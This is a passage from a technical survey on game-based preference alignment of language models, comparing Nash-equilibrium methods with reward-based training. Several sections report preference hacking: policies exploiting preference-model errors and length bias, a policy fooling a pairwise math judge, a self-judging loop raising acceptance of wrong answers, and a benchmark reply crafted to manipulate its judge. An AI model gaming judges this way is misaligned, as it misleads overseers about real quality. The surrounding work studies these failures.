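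The solution is a game with k + 1 players, each of whom gives one response and wins if the user likes it best. A player has to beat all its opponents at once, whereas the multiplayer game in MNPO rewards a policy for its average win rate over its opponents. If everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time on average. At a symmetric equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another response, so no response can beat k samples from the policy more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.

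Suppose people always pick their preferred answer when it is available and choose at random between identical copies. With a 51–49 split and k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives the majority's answer 53% of the time, and two samples from it win exactly two thirds of comparisons against either answer. With a 60–40 split, the policy gives the majority's answer 80% of the time. Once the majority reaches two thirds, the policy never gives the minority's answer unless k is larger.

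When the user sees only one sample from a policy designed for k samples, the guaranteed win rate falls to 1/(k + 1). The loss can be much smaller in practice. In the 51–49 example, a single sample still wins at least 49.5% of comparisons.

Training is harder to analyze than in the two-player game. Cai and Zheng show that gradient-based self-play can converge only to a symmetric equilibrium, but for k > 1 no general theorem guarantees that it converges. For a broad class of preferences, they also find an equivalent two-player game in which the last policy converges to an optimal one.

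### Moving from one response to the next

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* replaces the equilibrium with the long-run behavior of a random process. The process starts with a response from μ and repeatedly replaces the current response y with a new response y', chosen with probability proportional to

μ(y') exp(U(y, y'))

Here U measures how strongly people prefer y' to y, for instance [P(y' ≻ y) − ½]/τ. The process moves toward responses that people prefer to the current one, and the share of time it spends on each response approaches a unique distribution, which is the new training target.

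If scores fully explain the preferences, so that U is a difference in scores, this target equals both the regularized equilibrium and the reward-based solution. If the preferences are only slightly cyclic, the first step nearly reproduces the reward-based solution and the second adds most of the correction for cycles. In a simulation with 20 options, the process and the game gave nearly identical distributions.

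The process and the regularized equilibrium differ more when cycles are strong. In the A-B-C example with uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the process gives A 39% of the time, B 29% and C 32%, compared with 44%, 20% and 37% for the regularized equilibrium. As τ goes to zero, the process moves from A to C to B and back to A, spending a third of its time on each. An opponent can beat that even mixture 56.7% of the time, so the process doesn't protect against the strongest challenger. It doesn't protect minorities in a two-way split either, because with only two responses it exactly matches the regularized game.

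The paper defends the process by arguing that it can refine an answer the user has rejected. If three annotators' rankings form a cycle, independent draws from the Nash policy take an average of three tries to reach an annotator's favorite, while always moving to the response that most annotators prefer to the current one takes two. But drawing the three responses at random without repeats also takes an average of two tries, so avoiding repeats explains all of the improvement in this example.

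### Solving the game at inference time

Hosseini and colleagues solve a small game for each prompt without changing the model's weights. Their Best-of-Nash method samples N responses, uses a preference model to compare every pair, finds the equilibrium of the resulting table by linear programming, and samples the answer from that equilibrium. Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated mirror descent updates and returns the average of the iterates, which is easy to store because it is only a list of N probabilities. Both methods need 2,016 comparisons per prompt when N = 64.

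The table shows win rates against reference answers, counting a draw as half a win, on 100 prompts from each dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the judge. The "best average" column shows the win rate when the developer returns the response with the highest average win rate among the 64.

| Dataset | One sample (%) | Best average (%) | Best-of-Nash (%) | Nash Mirror Descent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
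| TL;DR | 62.9 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 45.7 | 48.8 | 46.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing among 64 responses. Solving the game adds one to three points over the best average, which could be noise with so few prompts. A small gain is expected if the equilibrium is usually a single response.

In a separate test on HelpSteer2, Best-of-Nash had a win rate of 68% with 128 samples, compared with 64% for selecting samples with a reward model trained on the same data. With Qwen3-0.6B, its win rate was 50.5%, compared with 41.5% for the same model fine-tuned with Nash-MD's policy gradient. However, the fine-tuned model takes far less compute to run because it needs only one sample per prompt.

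Hosseini and colleagues also bound the exploitability of both methods, but the bound requires more samples than there are possible responses, so it doesn't apply to 64 samples from a language model.

The final output can vary between runs even though each set has a single winner, because each run draws 64 new responses and a different one may win. This variety comes from sampling the base model, not from the equilibrium.

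### Measurements of diversity

Few researchers have measured the diversity of outputs after game-based training. *RSPO* reports Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's responses overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety. Among the penalties tested with self-play, reverse KL increased diversity the most. The proposed explanation is that μ learned from varied text and so gives high probability to several distinct kinds of response, and the penalty keeps the policy from losing them. In a synthetic example, self-play without a penalty could collapse onto one of several equally good responses. The game doesn't discourage this, because any mixture of tied responses is an equilibrium.

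These results compare self-play with a penalty to self-play without one, so they don't show how either compares to reward-based training. The closest to a direct comparison is the favorite-color experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, which had only three possible answers and a bonus for randomness. No published work seems to measure whether game-based training leaves a language model's ordinary responses more varied than reward-based training does. A fair test would sample both models at the same temperature and choose τ separately for each, so that both drift equally far from μ. It would also need prompts on which people are known to disagree, including some where their preferences form cycles and some where they simply split.

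## How policies exploit the preference oracle

A Nash equilibrium policy is hard to beat only under the preference function that defines the game. That function is usually a model's estimate P̂ of what people prefer, so training favors responses that win under P̂, even if people would not prefer them. Preference hacking means winning more comparisons under the preference oracle without improving by the standard the oracle is meant to approximate.

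A single error in the preference model can make the equilibrium policy always give a response that people rarely prefer. Suppose the A-B-C example has a fourth response, D. People prefer each of the other three to D 90% of the time, but the preference model gives D a 55% chance of beating each of them. D is then a Condorcet winner under the model, so the equilibrium policy always answers D. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the error if the model that wrote the test responses produces D only 1% of the time, because only about 2% of random pairs would compare D with a different response.

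If the preference model P̂ is off by at most ε on every pair, no policy can beat P̂'s equilibrium policy more than ½ + ε of the time under people's true preferences. But fitting P̂ keeps its error small only on average over the training pairs, and policy training favors responses whose win rates P̂ overestimates. Against a fixed opponent and with a KL penalty of strength τ, overestimating one response's win rate by 0.2 multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 7 at τ = 0.1, and by nearly 500 million at τ = 0.01.

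### What is different about comparisons

Reward models have the same weakness, which researchers call reward hacking. Comparisons change it in several ways, and not all of them help.

Win rates have the advantage of being bounded. If ordinary responses score between 0 and 5 and a reward model gives one strange response a score of 50, producing that response a tenth of the time adds as much to a policy's average score as scoring 5 every time. A win rate can't exceed 100%, which is only twice the 50% that an evenly matched response gets. But an exploit can still spread despite this bound, as D does when it takes over the policy with a win rate of 55%.

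A moving opponent has advantages, but it can also lead a policy to exploit the oracle's biases further than a fixed opponent would. Suppose the oracle favors the longer of two answers. Against a fixed opponent, a policy gains little from writing still more once its answers are clearly longer. In self-play, the opponent's answers grow too, so the policy keeps gaining from slightly longer answers until the KL penalty or a length limit stops the growth. The training reward stays at one half throughout, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Correcting for position bias does not remove the length bias.

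When data are scarce, a preference model's flexibility may also leave it with larger errors to exploit. Formenti and colleagues quantify this for K responses, in a case where scores explain the preferences exactly and the preference model learns each pair separately. With 100 labels per pair, their formulas guarantee (with 95% confidence) that the largest error is at most:

| Number of responses | Separate estimate for each pair | Estimate from scores |
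|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The ratio grows roughly with √K. These are upper bounds rather than typical errors, and a neural preference model does share information between pairs. The example also assumes that scores exist. If they don't, the reward model has errors that more data won't remove.

### Experiments that point in different directions

The best evidence that win rates reduce hacking comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score from each image's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When the scores came from the reward model UnifiedReward, they kept rising while the images shifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

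They then kept the reward model and changed only how they used its scores in training. In each group of eight images, an image's new reward was the share of the other seven that it outscored. In a further run, they replaced UnifiedReward with a model that compares two images directly. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts, while PickScore and the aesthetic score measure quality and were not used in training.

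| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Converting scores to win rates visibly reduced the drift toward dark images, but it accounts for only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench. The rest came with the new oracle. The evidence of hacking also comes mostly from the images, since the model trained on raw scores beats the starting model on every measure in the table. Hacking was clearer with another reward model, HPSv2, whose scores rose while the images became badly oversaturated and the UniGenBench result fell to 58.8. However, the conversion test did not include HPSv2.

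Wang and colleagues blame an "illusory advantage", which arises when all the images in a group have nearly the same score and dividing by the small standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large updates. Converting scores to win rates does not remove this effect, because GRPO normalizes win rates too, and a gap of 0.01 is enough to win a comparison. Eight scores spaced evenly from 3.00 to 3.07 produce the same updates as eight spaced evenly from 1 to 8, whether GRPO uses the scores or the win rates computed from them. The conversion does limit outliers. If one image scores far above seven nearly identical ones, its normalized reward is about 2.6 with scores and 1.5 with win rates. The benefit of win rates may therefore come from their bound rather than from larger differences within the group.

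A preliminary test on mathematics found the opposite. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and voted on whether its final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. In the pairwise version, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The researchers hoped the judge would be harder to fool with an incorrect solution if it also saw a correct one.

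The policy hacked the pairwise judge faster than the baseline judge. Training raised the judge's approval more efficiently, but the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Kenton and colleagues matched the number of judgments by taking seven votes instead of eight. They used the full dataset without holding out problems for validation, and didn't examine in detail what the pairwise policy had learned.

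*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies a loop in which one model writes answers to grade-school math problems and also judges them, without seeing the correct answer. The judge accepts or rejects each answer separately, and DPO then trains the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. With Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, while accuracy did not change significantly. In those three runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no such inflation.

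The effect was larger with Qwen3-4B, where acceptance rose from 72% to 94% and accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason, it got most answers right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. A control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval showed no inflation, so the judge caused the inflation, not DPO.

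The experiments changed different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the image test, UnifiedReward never compared two images, so biases specific to comparisons could not affect its judgments. The mathematics test asked which of two solutions is better instead of whether a solution is correct. Its baseline reward was a share of votes, already bounded between 0 and 1, so switching to comparisons could not help by limiting outliers. Zhou's judge also gave bounded verdicts, but the policy still exploited them.

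Comparisons are also less informative for solutions than for images, because two images are rarely equally good, while two solutions are often both right or both wrong. If 65% of solutions are correct and the two in a pair are independent, both are right or both are wrong in about 55% of pairs. The share is higher in practice because some problems are easier than others. A judge that has to pick a winner from such a pair must choose based on something other than correctness, and the chosen solution gets the full reward. If the judge evaluates each solution separately, two correct solutions can both earn the full reward. Nobody has yet compared single scores, win rates computed from those scores, and direct comparisons that allow ties on the same task with the same judge.

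### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

The usual defense against hacking is the KL penalty, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, not how reliable the oracle is on the policy's new responses. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single sample of a bad response can mislead DPO and IPO into a poor policy, even when the data cover the good responses well. Staying close to the starting model does not prevent this. The penalty can also be too strict. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), some good policies lay far from the reference policy, and a reward model trained to give cautious scores made the penalty unnecessary.

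Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, apply the same caution to preference functions. They consider every preference function Q that fits the comparison data almost as well as P̂ does, and judge the policy by the worst of them:

max over π of min over π' of min over plausible Q of Q_τ(π ≻ π')

where Q_τ is the payoff in the regularized game. This can go wrong in a way that pessimism about rewards does not. Suppose the data show that y₁ always beats y₂ but contain no comparisons with y₃. A cautious reward model would give y₃ a low score, and the policy would avoid it. In the game, the opponent can answer y₃, and one plausible Q says that y₃ always beats y₁. Without a KL penalty, the best worst-case policy then answers y₁ half the time and y₃ half the time, which guarantees a win rate of 25%. Half of its answers are responses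 that nobody has ever evaluated.

The remedy is to let the opponent use only responses that the data cover well. In the example, the policy can then always answer y₁. In general, it beats any well-covered policy with a probability of at least

½ − 2√(Cε)

Here ε is the average disagreement between plausible preference functions on pairs like those in the data, and C sets how far a policy may depart from the data and still count as covered. Setting C = 4, for instance, covers every policy that makes no response more than twice as likely as it is in the data. With C = 4, the guaranteed win rate is only 10% when ε = 0.01 and 37% when ε = 0.001.

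The practical algorithm is called pessimistic preference-based policy optimization (P3O). It trains the policy and the preference model together on

Q(π ≻ m) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + λ KL(P̂ ‖ Q)

Training updates the policy to raise this quantity and the preference model Q to lower it. The opponent m is a moving average of past policies, which the developer can mix with the policy that produced the data. The last term is an average over familiar pairs, so it adds a large penalty when Q changes its predictions on those pairs, but only a small one when Q lowers the win rate of an unfamiliar kind of response. PRPO is the same method with a Bradley-Terry reward model in place of the general preference model.

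Gupta and colleagues tested both on summarization with a 770-million-parameter policy and on helpful dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter policy. The baselines included REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method with a reward model, and Nash-EMA, the moving-average method of Munos and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each method's best checkpoint, and the table shows how often it preferred P3O.

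| Opponent | Summarization (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65 | 69 |
| REINFORCE | 63 | 54 |
| Nash-EMA | 66 | 33 |
| PRPO | 53 | 59 |

On summarization, all three baselines produced longer and longer summaries, while P3O and PRPO settled near the average length of the summaries people preferred. REINFORCE became wordier than P3O even though it stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, so KL divergence was a poor measure of hacking.

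Nash-EMA's clear win on helpfulness is harder to interpret. Nash-EMA and REINFORCE gave answers about 40–50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. More than half of Nash-EMA's answers were lists, as were nearly all of REINFORCE's. When the judge was told to look for concise as well as helpful answers, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. The ranking therefore depends on whether users want the longer answers. Either way, Nash-EMA shows that training a policy through a game does not by itself prevent it from drifting toward features the oracle favors.

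Pessimism assumes that the true preference function is among the plausible ones, and therefore that the serious errors occur where the data provide little information. If the labelers consistently favored long answers, the data support that bias and nothing in the method corrects it. The experiments also omitted the explicit restriction on the opponent, because the reference policy and the data were similar enough that it made no difference.

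*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler form of pessimism. The method trains several policies with a DPO-like loss on separate parts of the data, then combines them to favor responses they agree on. When the policy is a table of probabilities, the guarantee requires the data to cover one good policy rather than every possible policy.

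### An equilibrium for a range of preferences

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, also train against a worst-case preference function, but they define the range differently. The adversary may choose any Q that satisfies

Σ KL(Q(y ≻ y') ‖ P̂(y ≻ y')) ≤ ρ

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses to a prompt and the radius ρ is a budget for changing preferences. Moving a 54% preference to 50% uses about 0.003 of the budget, and moving a 75% preference to 50% uses about 0.14. The method therefore protects mainly against what they call fragile consensus, in which the policy relies on narrow majorities that a small change could reverse.

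Finding the worst case exactly can be intractable, so the method solves an approximate game with four players: the policy, a competitor, the adversarial preference function and a multiplier that penalizes the adversary for exceeding its budget. The approximation never overstates the policy's worst-case payoff, but it can understate it. Without an extra condition, the bound on this error is at least ρ/(4τ). One of the tests uses ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, which makes the bound at least 1 and therefore uninformative for a win rate, which lies between 0 and 1.

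The measured results are better than the bound suggests. The test used 60 artificial games, each containing a three-way cycle with one slim margin. Training with ρ = 0.2 raised the worst-case payoff within that radius in all 60 games, by 0.031 on average, which closed 96% of the gap between an ordinary Nash policy and the best possible one. But policies trained with too large a radius, ρ = 0.4, did worse on average than the ordinary Nash policy when the actual changes stayed within 0.05 or 0.1.

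Ahmed and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts, with PairRM as the oracle, and had three outside language models judge the results. Two training radii and three judges gave six comparisons with Nash-MD's policy gradient. The robust policy won five, with win rates from 58% to 73%, and tied the sixth at 49%. Neither radius was best for all three judges.

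The method assumes that the total error is small, but makes no assumption about where it occurs. This suits a population whose preferences differ somewhat from those of the labelers. It is less suited to hacking, where the oracle may be confidently wrong about a few unusual responses. If P̂ gives a response a 95% chance of winning and the true chance is 30%, that error alone adds 1.5 to the total, several times the limits (radii) used in these tests.

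*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) proposes risk-sensitive preference games, which replace the average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as a response's results against the opponents that beat it most often. This can expose failures that an average hides, but not errors in the preference function, which these games take as given.

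### Searching for comparisons to relabel

A developer can look for the oracle's errors and pay for new labels instead of training around those errors. Formenti and colleagues train five preference models on separate sets of prompts and measure how much the models' predictions vary. As in the method of Pásztor and colleagues, a Follower receives the Leader's response before writing its own, but here the Leader is trained to minimize the disagreement between the preference models and the Follower to maximize it. The algorithm, Stackelberg mirror descent-ascent (SMIDA), uses mirror descent for both players and lets the Follower learn faster. It provably converges to the game's regularized equilibrium when the policies are tables of probabilities.

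Disagreement among the five models was a useful sign of error. Their average prediction matched the correct label, which came from a language model instead of people, on 92% of comparisons in the tenth with the least disagreement, but on only 59% in the tenth with the most. Formenti and colleagues found that the closeness of the average prediction to one half was a slightly better sign of error. However, it would be useless as a goal for the Follower, which could maximize it by copying the Leader's response.

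They flagged a comparison if its disagreement was high enough to put it in the top tenth of those from the untrained models.

| | Untrained models (%) | Trained Leader and Follower (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons flagged | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Flagged comparisons that were errors, as a share of all comparisons | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Errors among all comparisons | 34.3 | 19.4 |

Training more than doubled the number of flagged errors per comparison generated. But labels are much harder to obtain than generated text, and the untrained models may yield more errors per label. About 44% of their flagged comparisons were errors (4.4 out of 10.0), compared with about 30% for the trained pair. Formenti and colleagues haven't tested whether relabeling these comparisons and retraining the preference models makes the models harder to exploit.

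The search assumes that errors cause disagreement, but Zhou's experiments show that this can be false. A panel of three judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, accepted an answer only if all three agreed, yet it accepted at least 55% of the Qwen policy's wrong answers after training. When the panel's verdict was the training reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted more of them. These judges scored single answers, but preference models trained on similar data could also share mistakes.

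Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison made its verdict less dependent on the answer it was grading. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't apply to tasks like writing an email to a professor about a late assignment.

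## Experiments against reward-based training

Game-based training can beat reward-based training in an experiment for reasons that have nothing to do with the game. A fair comparison has to hold six things fixed:

- the starting model
- the prompts
- the quality of the preference oracle
- the number of times each method consults the oracle
- the freshness of the responses, meaning how recently the policy in training produced them
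- the effort spent on tuning each method

Online training and tuning can matter more than the training objective. Lanchantin and colleagues raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 23 points just by moving from offline to online DPO. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates for each method they tested, and win rates changed by 5 to 10 points. They also ran SPPO and online DPO with no other tuning, and both models scored slightly below the model they started from. They draw no conclusions about either method from these runs, but another paper could easily have presented them as weak baselines.

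Most papers on game-based training compare it with DPO rather than with the standard reward-based methods, which are policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. Iterated DPO on fresh responses can have the same equilibrium as the game, so outperforming it is weak evidence that game-based training would also outperform PPO or GRPO.

The table shows how well the main experiments controlled for these differences. It includes Pairwise-RL, a version of PPO that learns from comparisons, which Xu, Zuo and colleagues tested at ByteDance in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025).

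| Method | Rival | Held fixed | Differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Iterated DPO | All six | – |
| SPO (simulated tasks) | Continuously updated reward model | Starting policy, tasks, oracle, freshness | Number of comparisons, some settings |
| INPO | Iterated DPO | Starting model, prompts, oracle, freshness | Possibly tuning |
| Pairwise-RL | PPO | Starting model, prompts, freshness | Oracle |
| DNO | Offline DPO | Starting model, prompts | Freshness, number of comparisons |

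### Simulated tasks

The SPO experiments come closest to directly testing win rates against scores, although they used simulated robots instead of language models. Swamy and colleagues compared SPO, which rewarded each attempt with its win rate against recent attempts, with a baseline that used scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Both methods used the same policy gradient algorithm and the same preference function. The baseline's reward model kept learning from new comparisons, which made the baseline stronger than a standard pipeline with a fixed reward model. When they froze the reward model partway through training, the baseline's performance consistently declined.

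The first experiment used cyclic preferences among three options. Averaged over 50 million training steps, SPO's choices almost exactly matched the equilibrium. The reward-based policy settled on a single option, even though it had a bonus for randomness 100 times as large as SPO's.

Another cyclic task used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The preference function favored attempts that got farther from the center, up to a distance of 10. An attempt also lost to any other that finished within 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle. Every direction therefore lost to the next one, so the equilibrium should cover all directions evenly. SPO's robot did this on average over training, but its direction kept moving around the circle, as the theory predicts for self-play.

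The results without cycles matter more for choosing between the two methods. In one set of tasks, the oracle always preferred the attempt with the higher true reward, which is the ideal case for a reward model. SPO still matched or beat the reward-model method with the same amount of experience. It also used fewer comparisons, about 1 million against 2.5 million, although Swamy and colleagues did not try to reduce the number for either method.

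When some of the oracle's answers were reversed at random, the reward model did better than SPO on some tasks, while SPO kept up on others. Fitting a model to many comparisons averages out some of the errors, whereas SPO used each answer directly. A trained preference model could probably provide the same benefit, but these experiments did not include one. Most language-model versions of the game use one, so this weakness may not carry over to them.

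SPO had a clear advantage when the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the last quarter of the attempt below a limit. A robot that behaved the same way throughout could earn at most four times the limit. SPO consistently exceeded that total by changing the robot's behavior near the end, while the reward-based method often struggled to. The reward model scored each step separately and added up the scores, so it could not represent a rule about the last quarter. A model that scored whole attempts could represent such a rule, and reward models for language usually score whole responses, so this result is not evidence against them.

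### What SPPO, INPO and DNO beat

The best-known language-model results come from 2024 experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. Scores are not comparable across rows because the experiments used different models and oracles.

| Method | Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) | Best DPO rival (%) |
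|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.1 | 28.5 | 26.4 (iterated) |
| DNO | Orca-2.5, based on Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 22.6 | 19.5 (offline) |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, after supervised training | 16.0 | 42.6 | 28.5 (iterated) |

None of these experiments included PPO or GRPO.

SPPO's developers also ran iterated DPO, using the same prompts, the same PairRM oracle and the same method of choosing settings. Their DPO model peaked at 24.2% in the second round and fell to 22.3% in the third, while SPPO reached 28.53%. The company Snorkel had already released a model trained from the same starting model with three rounds of DPO, also using PairRM, and it scored 26.4%. The two DPO models were trained in nearly the same way, yet their final scores differed by about 4 points, twice SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model. Before the adjustment for length, SPPO led Snorkel's model by only 31.0%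 to 30.2%. Iterated IPO, which also approximates the game, finished at 20.1%, below both DPO models.

INPO's larger lead is more impressive. INPO was tested with two oracles, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model that read both responses together. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval win rate followed by the Arena-Hard score.

| Oracle | Iterated DPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 28.3 / 24.2 | 37.6 / 34.7 |
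| Preference model | 28.5 / 29.6 | 42.6 / 37.8 |

With the reward model as oracle, INPO still beat DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval. A reward model's preferences cannot contain cycles, so most of INPO's 14.1-point lead with the preference model probably doesn't come from handling cyclic preferences. One candidate is INPO's loss, which sets a fixed target for the gap in each pair, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The KL penalty contributes little, since INPO still scored 41.6% without it. On AlpacaEval, switching from the reward model to the preference model added 5 points for INPO and almost nothing for DPO, but on Arena-Hard it added 5.4 points for DPO.

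INPO's lead was also much smaller on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. INPO averaged 60.0%, compared with 58.8% for iterated DPO and 55.5% for the starting model.

DNO's headline rise from 7% to 33% compares the starting model's raw win rate with the trained model's length-controlled one. Measured consistently, the win rate rose from 7.0% to 34.4% raw and from 10.8% to 33.1% length-controlled. This run also used about ten times as many prompts as the comparison with DPO. With equal numbers of prompts, DNO's length-controlled win rate was only 3.1 points higher than offline DPO's, and DNO had the advantage of fresh responses.

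More recent work has not filled the gap. Liu and colleagues note that PPO and GRPO could perform COMAL's updates, but neither is among the eight opponents in their main Llama-3 experiment. COMAL won 78.6% of comparisons with offline DPO, but only 60.2% with iterated IPO and 64.2% with INPO. Much of its lead over DPO may therefore come from using fresh responses.

Munos and colleagues compared Nash-MD with a reward-based policy gradient in a summarization experiment. Zeng and colleagues cite its best result, a 59.8% win rate over RLHF, although Munos and colleagues cautioned that the experiment could not show that any method was superior.

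### An independent test of DNO

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues published the first independent re-implementation of DNO that they know of. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, so the models are old by current standards. The main runs lasted three rounds. The teacher, GPT-4o, rated the responses of the model being trained (the student) and added a response of its own.

The evaluation used AlpacaEval's instructions, but with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, so the scores can't be compared with the public leaderboard. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

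| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (%) | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 6.8 |
| Supervised training, 3 passes | 33.7 | 5.4 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 | 7.1 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0 | 9.9 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3 | 18.4 |
| DNO with an open-weight rater, round 3 | 40.1 | 16.3 |

DNO's gains therefore carry over to other models. The trained Llama model even scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4%. But the comparison with offline DPO has the same weakness as in the original paper, because only DNO trained on fresh responses. Against an older GPT-4, offline DPO scored 66.4%, above the first two rounds of DNO but below the third, which scored 70.2%.

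The average answer also grew longer, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. The rating step did not explicitly control for length.

The open-weight raters were Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for the Llama student and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral student. They preserved 62% and 82% of the gains from using GPT-4o, so the rating step doesn't require a proprietary model. The whole procedure may still require one, because the researchers did not record which model wrote the teacher's responses in these runs.

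Tsai and colleagues then varied the procedure for Llama. Replayed pairs are training pairs carried over from earlier rounds.

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five student responses per prompt | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's response wins | 38.0 | 38.6 | 4,802 |
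| Teacher's response always labeled the winner | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |
| No replayed pairs | 35.0 | 41.6 | 2,489 |
| One student response per prompt | 44.9 | 39.7 | 3,251 |
| Three student responses per prompt | 46.0 | 41.4 | 2,700 |
| Seven student responses per prompt | 44.2 | 38.8 | 3,116 |

On the length-controlled measure, the teacher's responses and the replayed pairs matter a great deal, while the number of student responses hardly matters. This fits poorly with an explanation based on the game. With one student response per prompt, every training pair compares the student with the teacher rather than two of the student's own responses, yet the model did as well as with five. The variant without teacher responses, which is the closest to self-play, scored about the same as offline DPO.

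Unlike the length-adjusted win rates, the raw win rates barely change when the teacher's responses are removed. The variant that always labels the teacher's response the winner and the variant that uses one student response per prompt produced answers of nearly the same average length, but the adjustment lowered the first variant's score by 6.8 points and raised the second's by 5.2. This isn't necessarily an error, since the adjustment depends on how length and the judge's choices vary across instructions. But the apparent benefit of the teacher's responses depends on the adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues have not validated for such long answers.

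The evidence for replay is somewhat stronger. The variant without replayed pairs started from a different checkpoint, after supervised training. Its length-controlled win rate was 9.9 points lower than that of a run with replay from the same checkpoint, and its raw win rate was 3.5 points lower.

Every result comes from a single run, so how much the scores would vary across repeated runs is unknown. A second run of the full procedure, in a slightly different configuration, scored 43.9% instead of 45.3%. A third used the same minimum difference in rating but different scripts and a limit on training steps, and scored 37.7%. That drop is about as large as the drop from removing the teacher's responses.

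### When the teacher is also the judge

In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated all the responses, judged the benchmark and supplied the answers that the student had to beat. The student could therefore score better simply by writing more like GPT-4o. In each round, a GPT-4o response won between 23% and 67% of the new training pairs.

Researchers call this problem preference leakage. A judge tends to favor models trained on data that it or a related model generated. *Preference Leakage* (2026), which Tsai and colleagues cite, developed a score for this bias. The score averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and about 3–9% when the judge and the generator belonged to the same model family. These figures come from other settings, so subtracting them from DNO's gains would not give a corrected result.

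Leakage could explain part of the drop after Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher's responses, because the student lost both good answers and examples of how its judge writes. The runs with open-weight raters do not distinguish between these explanations. Llama gained 8.4 points with its open-weight rater and 13.6 with GPT-4o, either because GPT-4o rates more accurately or because it steers the student toward answers that it will later prefer as judge. Using a judge from another model family would be a better test. The original DNO experiments had the same problem, with GPT-4 Turbo as teacher, rater, judge and opponent. SPPO and INPO were less exposed to it because they took their feedback from smaller open models.

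A benchmark can also be exploited without leakage. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which Tsai and colleagues also cite, tested a "null model" that gives the same reply to every instruction. That reply, written to manipulate the judge, achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Any normal user would prefer a real answer, but the length adjustment does not correct for this kind of cheating.

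The null model shows that a high score on AlpacaEval can reflect weaknesses in the judge, though it doesn't show that SPPO, DNO or INPO exploits those weaknesses. After training with DNO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. These results don't establish that the two models were about equally capable.

### Comparisons inside PPO

Pairwise-RL comes closer to the missing comparison, because its rival is PPO and most of its benchmarks don't depend on a judge's taste. Xu and colleagues kept PPO as the training algorithm but replaced the scalar reward with

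P̂(y ≻ a | x)

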